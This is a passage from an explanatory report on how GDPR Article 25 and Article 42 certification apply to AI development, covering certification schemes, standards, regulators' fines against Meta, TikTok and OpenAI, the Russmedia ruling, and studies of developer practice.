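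3. A certification body audits the applicant and issues the certificate. This is usually a private company whose competence and independence an official body has confirmed, though a supervisory authority can also issue certificates.
4. The certificate lasts for up to three years and is renewable. The certification body or the authority must withdraw it if the holder no longer meets the criteria.

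Certification is voluntary. Under Article 42(4), it does not reduce the holder's responsibility or limit a regulator's powers. Regulators must take certification into account when they set a fine, but the EDPB says it can count for or against the holder.

*Certification as guidance for data protection by design* (2023) argues that controllers can legitimately expect regulators to accept safeguards that the regulators have approved as criteria. This is reasonable for the choice of safeguard. If approved criteria require staff training every year, a regulator could hardly criticise a controller for training staff only once a year. The argument is weaker for how well a safeguard works, because regulators cannot know when they approve criteria how many names a redaction tool will miss in a particular archive.

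### Is there such a thing as a "GDPR-certified model"?

Certification under Article 42 covers processing operations by controllers and processors, which excludes whole companies, individual data protection officers and products on their own. The EDPB's *Certification criteria assessment* (2021), a consultation draft, explains that with a standalone product, no controller or processor is yet processing personal data. A software company therefore can't apply for a certificate for a tool that runs only on its clients' premises.

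By the same reasoning, a developer can't certify a file of model weights that it offers for download. If the weights contain personal data, the developer's own storage of them is processing, but a certificate for that storage would not cover what downloaders do. The developer has these options:

| Object | Can the developer certify it? | What the certificate would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Weights offered for download | No | Nothing |
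| Data collection and training | Yes, as a controller | The developer's own training process |
| A hosted service for business customers | Yes, usually as a processor | Prompts, answers and logs on the developer's servers |
| A customer's assistant built on the model | No, only the customer can | The customer's processing, including its use of the model |

The EDPB's draft describes a company that sells online personnel management software and has a certificate only for storing the data. The company may not claim that it has certified the use of its software for personnel management. Similarly, an AI developer with a certificate for its hosting service should not advertise its model as certified.

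Anyone who relies on a certificate should read its "target of evaluation", the exact processing that the auditor assessed. In its 2019 guidelines, the EDPB accepts that a bank could certify only the secure log-in to its website, provided that the certificate makes this clear. Such a certificate would not show how the bank uses its customers' data after they log in. An AI company could likewise certify its log-in without certifying how it trains its models.

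To define the target, the applicant has to describe where the processing starts and ends, which data it involves and how it connects to other systems. The invented insurer's map of ten data flows would provide much of this. The insurer would have to justify leaving out the flow from its logs to the cloud company's support staff.

Certification also comes late for data protection by design, because the duty begins at the planning stage and the auditor needs actual processing to assess. The criteria are public, however, so a project team can use them as a free checklist before building anything. How much this helps depends on how specific the criteria are. The 2023 article found that most criteria in one Luxembourg scheme restated the GDPR as a list of actions, such as designing policies that cover data protection by design. A British scheme for online services used by children was much more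 detailed.

### Which schemes exist?

The EDPB's official register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, had 17 entries in 2026. These include rules for accrediting certification bodies and old versions of schemes, so there are nearer ten separate schemes. Most of the schemes are general, though Germany's AUDITOR covers cloud services, and none is specific to AI.

GDPR-CARPA, the Luxembourg scheme in the 2023 article, was the first scheme a regulator approved under Article 42. According to *GDPR-CARPA certification mechanism*, by Luxembourg's supervisory authority, the CNPD, the authority wrote the scheme with members of the audit profession, and auditors must follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance reports. The EDPB register shows that the scheme is open only to organisations in Luxembourg and excludes joint controllers, so hospitals that jointly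 trained a model could not use it.

Europrivacy became the first European Data Protection Seal in October 2022, more than four years after the GDPR began to apply. The European Centre for Certification and Privacy in Luxembourg owns the scheme. According to Europrivacy, it can cover almost any processing, including processing that uses AI, and certificate holders are audited every year. EuroPriSe, which is for processors only, and the Dutch company Brand Compliance now have European seals too.

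It is less clear which AI-specific checks a Europrivacy auditor makes. The register lists a document of "complementary contextual" checks among those the EDPB assessed for the 2022 version, but no such document for the current version, approved in April 2026. A buyer should therefore ask whether the auditor tested for memorisation, for example.

Europrivacy's owner also sells a separate certification called AIA Cert, which Europrivacy's *Certification Schemes* describes as based on the AI Act and other international AI rules. *Preparing for the AI Act* (Tassone, 2026) recommends using AIA Cert for AI governance and Europrivacy for the personal data involved. Tassone's firm sells Europrivacy services, but the distinction is correct because AIA Cert is not a GDPR certificate.

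### How many certificates are there?

No public total of certificates seems to exist for any of the schemes. Europrivacy's registry requires users to type at least three characters of a name, so they can check one supplier but can't count all the holders. In January, Europrivacy's *Happy New Year 2026* (2026) said that "many more" certificates had followed in 2025, without giving a number. The CNPD's *Annual report 2025* (2026) announcement gives figures for complaints (846), investigations (59) and training sessions (36), but not for certificates.

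At least one certificate involves AI. Aindo, a synthetic data company, announced that it was the first to obtain Europrivacy certification for generating such data in healthcare. Aindo's *What is Europrivacy and why does it matter?* dates this to July 2024 and says that a Europrivacy audit includes interviews and tests as well as documents. The certificate covers Aindo's processing, so it does not show that every dataset the company produces is anonymous. There is no public sign of a certificate for training a large language model.

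### Certification as a route for transfers

Since April 2026, certification has also been a practical way to send personal data outside Europe. The CNPD's *International data transfers* (2026) describes two EDPB decisions. One opened the ordinary Europrivacy seal to organisations outside the EEA that are subject to the GDPR. The other approved a special version of the seal as a safeguard for transfers, like standard contractual clauses (SCCs).

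In the transfer version, the importer applies for the certificate. PPC Land's *Europrivacy gets EU seal of approval as a data transfer tool* (2026) lists the main conditions:

- The importer must not be subject to the GDPR itself, and joint controllers can't take part.
- It must sign binding commitments to the exporter, which the people concerned can enforce.
- It must assess its country's law. If that law would prevent compliance, the application ends there.
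- No transfer may start until the importer has the certificate, though auditors can use fake data for some of the earlier checks.
- If it loses the certificate, it must return or delete the data.

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 07/2022 on certification as a tool for transfers* (2023), an exporter that relies on certification is still responsible for the transfer. PPC Land's suggestion that exporters will no longer have to negotiate and assess terms for each transfer is therefore only partly true. The exporter must check that the certificate is valid and covers the transfer, and that the certification body is accredited. It must also consider whether the certificate is effective given the foreign country's law. For this it may rely on the certification body's review of the importer's legal assessment, which could save a small exporter a lot of work.

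The hypothetical insurer's annotation firm in India could probably apply for certification. A €30,000 audit (an invented figure) would make little sense for one client, because SCCs need no audit. Spread over 30 European clients, the audit would cost €1,000 per client, provided the auditor accepted all the transfers as closely related. The insurer should use SCCs unless the firm already has a suitable certificate.

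### Standards that are not GDPR certificates

AI suppliers often offer other certificates and standards as proof of good practice. These are the most relevant:

| Standard | What an assessor examines |
|---|---|
| ISO 31700-1 (2023) | Whether a company designs consumer products to protect privacy throughout their life |
| EN 17529 (2022) | Whether a manufacturer or service provider builds in data protection before customers use the product |
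| ISO/IEC 27701 | An organisation's system for managing personal data, including policies, responsibilities and internal audits |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | An organisation's system for managing AI, including how it assesses risks and impacts |
| European standards for the AI Act, still in preparation | Whether a high-risk AI system or its provider meets particular requirements of the Act |

None of these is an Article 42 certification scheme, because neither a supervisory authority nor the EDPB has approved any of them as GDPR certification criteria. TechGDPR's *GDPR certification* warns against confusing an ISO/IEC 27701 certificate with an Article 42 certificate.

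The two management standards, ISO/IEC 27701 and ISO/IEC 42001, concern how an organisation runs itself. A company could have a sound procedure for choosing, approving and reviewing its redaction tools and still use one that misses 20% of names. An auditor would check that the company follows its procedure and corrects problems, but would not normally measure the miss rate in a particular training set. The EDPB also notes that industry standards often aim to protect the organisation against threats, whereas the GDPR protects people's rights.

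The AI Act standards will have a legal effect that the others lack. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements it covers. The presumption does not extend to the GDPR, and the requirements of the two laws can be in tension. The AI Act requires training data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative, which may be a reason to collect more data, but the GDPR's data minimisation principle requires developers to justify any personal data they collect.

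EN 17529 may be the most useful of these standards for data protection by design, because it covers the producers that Articles 25 and 42 leave out. The developer of a downloadable model can't get a GDPR certificate for the weights, but it can follow EN 17529 and publish the results. Buyers could ask for this in tenders.

### Codes of conduct

Under Article 40, an industry association can write a code of conduct that explains how the GDPR applies to its sector, and submit it to a regulator for approval. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) says that businesses see great potential in codes, but that regulators had approved only two EU-wide ones, both for cloud services. The Commission asked regulators to set clear timelines for approving codes and certifications, according to EU Cloud CoC's *Echoes of Synergy*. Luxembourg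 approved its first sectoral code in 2025. A code for AI developers could set out, for example, which extraction tests to run before release. The code would carry less formal weight under Article 25 than under Articles 24, 28 and 32, which mention both codes and certification, because Article 25(3) mentions only certification.

### Is certification worth having?

Certification can help small buyers most. The physiotherapy practice with six staff, for example, can look up what a supplier's certificate covers. Under Article 28(5), a processor can use certification as part of the evidence that it offers sufficient guarantees. If two suppliers have certificates under the same scheme for similar services, the practice can also compare them on the same criteria, which is hard to do with marketing brochures.

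So far, this benefit is mostly theoretical for AI. More than eight years after the GDPR began to apply, there are about ten certification schemes, none specific to AI, and nobody has published enough figures to show how widely companies use them. Europrivacy's *Major Change in International Data Transfers* (2026) says early adopters reduced their risks and costs, but gives no figures.

The EDPB considers documents alone insufficient, and Europrivacy's audits include tests, so the complaint that certification only checks paperwork is too broad. But those tests can still be shallow. Suppose an auditor checks 60 of the invented insurer's 20,000 redacted files and finds no missed names. By the rule of three, this shows with about 95% confidence only that fewer than 5% of the files contain a missed name, which could still be almost 1,000 files. Checking 500 files, as the insurer itself plans to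 do, would be far more informative.

Deeper audits cost more. The EDPB's *GDPR certification* (2026), a factsheet for organisations, says that the price depends on the organisation's size, the complexity of the processing and the scope of the certificate, and that certification verifies that safeguards "are working effectively". The EDPB's guidelines are worded more cautiously. They state that certification does not in itself prove compliance and that a shallower evaluation makes a certificate less significant. A buyer should therefore ask for the audit's method and sample sizes as well as the certificate.

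The insurer should ask its cloud company for an Article 42 certificate covering the storage and computing services it plans to use. If the company has only an ISO/IEC 27701 certificate, that is some evidence of orderly management, but the insurer must check the deletion settings and support access itself.

The insurer should not pay to certify its own assistant yet. The assistant is not in use, and its search index contains medical reports. Europrivacy excludes biomedical data, so the insurer would first have to ask whether that exclusion covers the reports. For now, it would do better to spend the money on testing the redaction and the search index, because an auditor would want to see those results anyway.

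## How have regulators and courts applied Article 25, and does it work?

Regulators have imposed fines worth hundreds of millions of euros under Article 25, mostly for the design of social media platforms. In the leading AI cases, they have used it more narrowly, to demand age checks.

### What the Future of Privacy Forum found

Michelakaki and Barros Vale wrote the main study of enforcement, *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default* (2023), for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit. They found more than 150 regulators' decisions that mentioned Article 25 and analysed the cases they considered most important, a sample of 82 regulators' decisions and 10 court rulings from before March 2023. Because they chose cases for their importance, the study shows how regulators reason, but not how often regulators find a breach or how large a typical fine is.

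Several of the findings matter to AI developers:

- Regulators often find a breach of Article 25 together with a breach of an Article 5 principle, though some decisions cite no principle at all.
- They have little sympathy for arguments about cost. Italy's authority fined Bologna's airport €40,000 over a whistleblowing system that left reports unencrypted, although the airport said encryption would be too expensive.
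- They expect controllers to supervise contractors. Poland's authority found that the energy company Fortum had breached Article 25(1) by failing to audit a contractor from which intruders copied the data of 137,314 customers.
- They apply the duty to accuracy as well as secrecy. Ireland's regulator fined the Irish Credit Bureau €90,000 after a faulty software change corrupted 15,120 loan records, and said the bureau should have had a documented process for managing changes. A developer that updates a model without repeating its tests runs a similar risk.
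- They are often reluctant to say which measure would have been enough, and they rarely discuss privacy-enhancing technologies.

The authorities disagree most about how to apply Article 25 before any harm has occurred. Belgium's finance ministry required people to create a Microsoft account to read tax documents. The complainants had never logged in with one, but the Belgian authority held that Article 25 could apply even without any processing. Italy's authority warned the phone company Iliad for making customers consent to marketing that it was not carrying out. Austria's authority, by contrast, refused to act on a complaint about an insecure public repository because the complainant could not show that anyone had improperly seen his data. Finland's authority only warned a company that had asked clients for health data, because it had not yet collected any.

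The Belgian view fits the wording of Article 25 better, but a developer can't count on every authority to share it or to apply Article 25 consistently. The Belgian authority itself cited Article 25 in only one of five cases about politicians who misused personal data in election campaigns.

### The large Irish fines

Ireland's regulator supervises many of the big technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Four of its decisions account for most of the money at stake:

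| Decision | Total fine | Part based on Article 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram's settings for children (2022) | €405 million | €75 million |
| Facebook's scraped data (2022) | €265 million | All of it |
| TikTok's settings for children (2023) | €345 million | €165 million, jointly with Article 5 |
| Facebook's 2018 breach (2024) | €251 million | €240 million |

#### Scraped data

Facebook let people search for friends by phone number or email address. Scrapers used the same tools to match random numbers to profiles, and a dataset covering 533 million users appeared online. Meta argued that it had followed industry best practice by limiting the number of searches and employing a team to combat scraping. According to Michelakaki and Barros Vale, the regulator considered these measures ineffective against a known risk. It suggested that Facebook could have detected bots, or returned a selection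 of near matches instead of the exact profile.

The Data Protection Commission (2022) found breaches only of Article 25(1) and 25(2). It imposed fines totalling €265 million, of which €150 million was for the by-design duty and €115 million for the by-default duty. The decision is the clearest proof that Article 25 can support a very large fine by itself.

#### TikTok's settings for children

In the second half of 2020, TikTok made new accounts public by default, including those of children. The Data Protection Commission fined it €100 million for this under Article 25 and the data minimisation principle (*Inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited*, 2023). It added €65 million under Article 25(1) and the security principle over Family Pairing, a feature that linked a child's account to an adult's, and €180 million for poor transparency. TikTok pointed out that some children had switched to private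 accounts. The regulator replied that the default had exposed all of them when they registered.

Age checks were more contentious. The Irish regulator proposed to find that TikTok's checks complied with Article 25, but Italy's authority objected (Data Protection Commission, 2023). The dispute went to the EDPB, which had "serious doubts" about the checks but could not reach a conclusion because it lacked information about the state of the art, according to EFDPO's *Following EDPB Decision, TikTok ordered to eliminate unfair design practices concerning children*.

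#### Facebook's 2018 breach

In 2017, Facebook introduced a video uploader. When someone used it together with two older features, one of which showed a profile as another user would see it, the software produced a token giving full access to that other user's account. In September 2018, attackers exploited this to get into about 29 million accounts, including about 3 million in the EEA. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* lists fines of €130 million for violating the by-design duty, €110 million for violating the by-default duty and €11 million for failures in reporting and documenting the breach. Meta said it would appeal, according to National Technology News' *Meta fined €250m over GDPR failings that led to 2018 breach*.

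#### What an AI developer can infer

None of these decisions concerned an AI model, but their reasoning carries over in several ways:

- A feature can breach Article 25 while working exactly as its designers intended. The invented insurer's search across claims would be an example if it gave a precise answer to anyone who typed in an address.
- Following industry practice is not a defence if the practice does not stop a known attack. A limit on the number of queries may not be enough for a model from which researchers can extract personal data.
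- The by-default duty covers permissions inside the software as well as the settings users see. If an AI agent only has to read a calendar, its token should not also let it send emails.
- Testing each feature separately is not enough. The 2018 flaw appeared only when three features worked together, and an AI agent may combine many more.

Which article a regulator applies also depends on how it frames its inquiry. Meta stored Facebook passwords in readable form, which is a design failure, but in September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) decided the case under the provisions on security and breach notification. The €485 million fine for TikTok's transfers to China was based on Article 46. Counting Article 25 decisions therefore understates how often regulators penalise bad design.

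### How far does *Russmedia* reach?

The Court of Justice gave Article 25 a more demanding role in *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided on 2 December 2025. In 2018, an unknown person posted an advert on Russmedia's Romanian online marketplace that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed the advert within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

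The Court held that Russmedia was a controller, jointly with the advertiser. It published adverts for its own commercial purposes, and its terms allowed it to reuse them. Relying on Articles 5(2) and 24 to 26, the Court required a marketplace operator to do the following before publication:

1. Identify adverts that contain special category data.
2. Check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe.
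3. If not, refuse the advert unless the advertiser can show that the person has given explicit consent or that another Article 9 exception applies.

The operator must also take security measures against the copying of such adverts. It can't avoid these duties by relying on the EU's liability exemption for hosting companies. Removing the advert promptly was not enough, because the duty applied before anyone complained.

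The ruling fits AI services that publish what their users make. If an image generator posts its results directly to a social network, the company running both has its own commercial purposes and decides how the images spread. A court could reasonably expect it to screen for sexual images of real people before posting them. The fact that the images were fake would not help the company, since the Romanian advert was false too. A website that hosts users' datasets or fine-tuned models could be in a similar position, depending on its terms and how it promotes the uploads.

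The *Russmedia* ruling is harder to apply to training data. A developer that scrapes the web is already a controller, and it knows that some pages will mention people's illnesses or sex lives, much as the Court expected Russmedia to know what advertisers might post. That supports filtering before training rather than waiting for complaints. But the Court was concerned with publication to anyone on the internet, and training does not publish the text. A scraper also has nobody to ask for proof of consent, unlike a marketplace, which can question the advertiser. Applied literally, the three steps would force a developer to discard every sensitive passage about anyone else, which no filter can do reliably. *GC and Others*, the search engine case that the EDPB's draft scraping guidelines draw on, is a closer comparison because it adapts the duty to what the operator can do.

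An ordinary chatbot answer falls between these cases because the service shows it to one user. *Russmedia* would be more relevant if the service let users publish their conversations on pages that search engines can find.

### Where Article 25 appears in AI cases

Italy's authority, the Garante, has brought the best-known cases against AI companies. Its fine of €15 million against OpenAI, which it announced in December 2024, rested on five sets of charges. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists them in the judgment that annulled the fine:

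| Charge | GDPR provisions |
|---|---|
| No proof of a legal basis for training before it began | Articles 5(2) and 6 |
| Inadequate information about the processing | Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13 |
| No system for checking users' ages | Articles 24 and 25(1) |
| Failure to notify the Garante of a data breach | Article 33 |
| Failure to run a public information campaign it had ordered | Article 83(5)(e) |

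The Garante thus applied Article 25 only to age checks and relied on other articles for training. This is surprising, because it had evidence about how the training was designed. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI said that it excluded websites containing large volumes of personal data and used software to remove personal information during fine-tuning. OpenAI also submitted an impact assessment whose first draft dated from February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. To test the by-design duty, the Garante could have asked what OpenAI had assessed before the launch and how well its filters worked.

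The court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds, without considering any of this. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open, and the court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) cites the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, who stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Neither the fine nor its annulment is therefore evidence of whether OpenAI's design was lawful.

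In April 2025 the Garante fined the US company Luka €5 million over Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend. It again found that the company had not identified a legal basis or informed users properly, and that the lack of age checks breached Article 25. It opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained the model.

Older cases about less prominent kinds of AI are more informative about design. Michelakaki and Barros Vale report that Spain's authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona €2.52 million for using facial recognition to keep out people with relevant convictions. The authority cited Article 25(1) and data minimisation, and noted that a simple mask would defeat the system. Italy's authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million after examining its rider-ranking algorithm and its data systems. The Article 25 finding concerned the data systems, which gave staff access to far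 more information about riders and customers than their tasks required. The insurer's single search index would have had the same fault.

Garante Privacy (2026) reported that it had warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, which can produce realistic fakes from a person's picture or voice, but a warning to users does not require the companies to change their designs. In February 2026, Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry into X over sexualised images of real people made with Grok. It named Article 25 among the provisions it would examine, so the inquiry could test how the duty applies to what a generative model can produce.

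In the decisions described here, no regulator or court considered whether a language model's developer should have removed duplicates, tested for memorisation or used differential privacy. The Cologne court's ruling on Meta's training did not settle that question either.

### Is the duty too vague, and does it come too late?

In *The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)*, Rubinstein and Good (2020) argued that companies might respond to the article by adding procedures and carrying on with "business as usual", or by developing new technical architectures. The wording does not clearly require new architectures. It requires measures to be appropriate and effective, but does not specify whether an engineer should use pseudonyms, differential privacy or a smaller dataset.

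Defenders of Article 25's broad wording usually reply that a more specific rule would become outdated. Legislators who agreed the GDPR in 2016 could not have listed tests for extracting text from language models, yet the existing wording covers them. Michelakaki and Barros Vale also reject the claim that the article is too vague to enforce, and the Irish fines support their view.

An enforceable duty can still be a poor guide for engineers. Designers have to choose among many measures before anything has gone wrong, without a regulator's advantage of seeing after a leak which measure was missing. The EDPB's difficulty with TikTok's age checks shows that regulators can also struggle to apply an open standard. Because Article 25's standard depends on the state of the art, it works only if someone keeps track of what that is.

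Regulators' decisions can supply some of the missing detail. Two cases in the Future of Privacy Forum study concerned software that monitored students during online exams. Denmark's authority approved a system at the IT University of Copenhagen, which had looked for the least intrusive product on the market, recorded only during the exam and deleted the encrypted recordings after 21 days. Italy's authority fined Bocconi University €200,000 for software that captured unnecessary details, such as which applications students had open, and for keeping data for more than five years. An engineer who read both decisions would know fairly well what to build, but nothing comparable exists yet for training a language model.

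The complaint about timing is harder to answer. The decision on scraped data came more than three years after the period it covered, and the decision on the 2018 breach took over six years. Language models are usually obsolete long before that. When the 2018 case ended, a deputy commissioner criticised the "failure to build in data protection requirements throughout the design and development cycle" (Data Protection Commission, 2024), but the vulnerable feature had been gone since 2018.

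Besides issuing fines, regulators can order companies to stop processing data. In March 2023, the Garante temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and in April it set conditions for lifting the ban. By 28 April, OpenAI had added an age gate, a form for objecting to the use of personal data, and a way for users to keep their conversations out of training. The intervention changed the product quickly but did not change the model OpenAI had already trained.

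### What do developers do in practice?

Studies of developers suggest that the duty often does not reach them in a form they can use. In *Privacy by designers*, Hadar, Hasson and colleagues (2018) report that the 27 developers they interviewed tended to think of privacy as security against outsiders. A developer with that view would encrypt the claim files carefully without asking whether the project needed them. In *Why developers cannot embed privacy into software systems?*, Senarath and Arachchilage (2018) report that the 36 developers they studied struggled to turn privacy requirements into design techniques.

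The most relevant study for AI is by Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024), who interviewed 35 people developing consumer AI products. Compliance with laws and company policies guided most of their privacy work, and they had little motivation to go beyond the minimum. Few knew about the privacy risks specific to AI. These findings support both sides of the argument about vagueness. Legal duties clearly influence what these teams do, but a team that has never heard of memorisation will not address it in response to a duty that does not mention it.

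Organisations may also neglect the duty in their records and project management. Michelakaki and Barros Vale cite voluntary audits of 11 groups of English schools by the British regulator, which enforces a nearly identical rule. Eight groups (72%) had not documented their data minimisation and pseudonymisation measures, and six (54%) had not built privacy into their project management.

This evidence is limited because the interviewees may not be typical, and none of the studies compares the same kind of product with and without Article 25.

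### What evidence would show that Article 25 changes designs?

A change that follows a legal duty may have another cause. TikTok made accounts of users under 16 private by default in January 2021, eight months before the Irish inquiry opened, so the fine cannot have caused that change. The threat of a fine might have caused it, but so might bad publicity or Britain's new code for children's online services.

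Better evidence could come from several sources:

- **Dated design records.** Regulators could ask a random sample of AI developers for successive versions of their impact assessments and count how often the analysis led them to drop a data source, choose another architecture or change a default.
- **Differences between markets.** Researchers could compare the default settings of the same chatbots inside and outside the EEA at launch. If services trained on conversations by default only outside it, European law would be a likely reason, though not necessarily Article 25.
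- **Effects on competitors.** After a decision against one company, researchers could check whether others with the same feature changed it, and whether the known attack still worked on them.
- **Tests of models.** Auditors could measure how much personal data they can extract from successive models and compare developers that had to report such tests with those that did not.

The insurer's records would be useful in such a study. The insurer first planned to train on 1.2 million files and ended up with about 20,000, none of them injury claims. To credit Article 25 with that reduction, a researcher would need notes from the time showing that the insurer ran its pilot and set its 4% target because of the legal duty, not because training on fewer files was cheaper.
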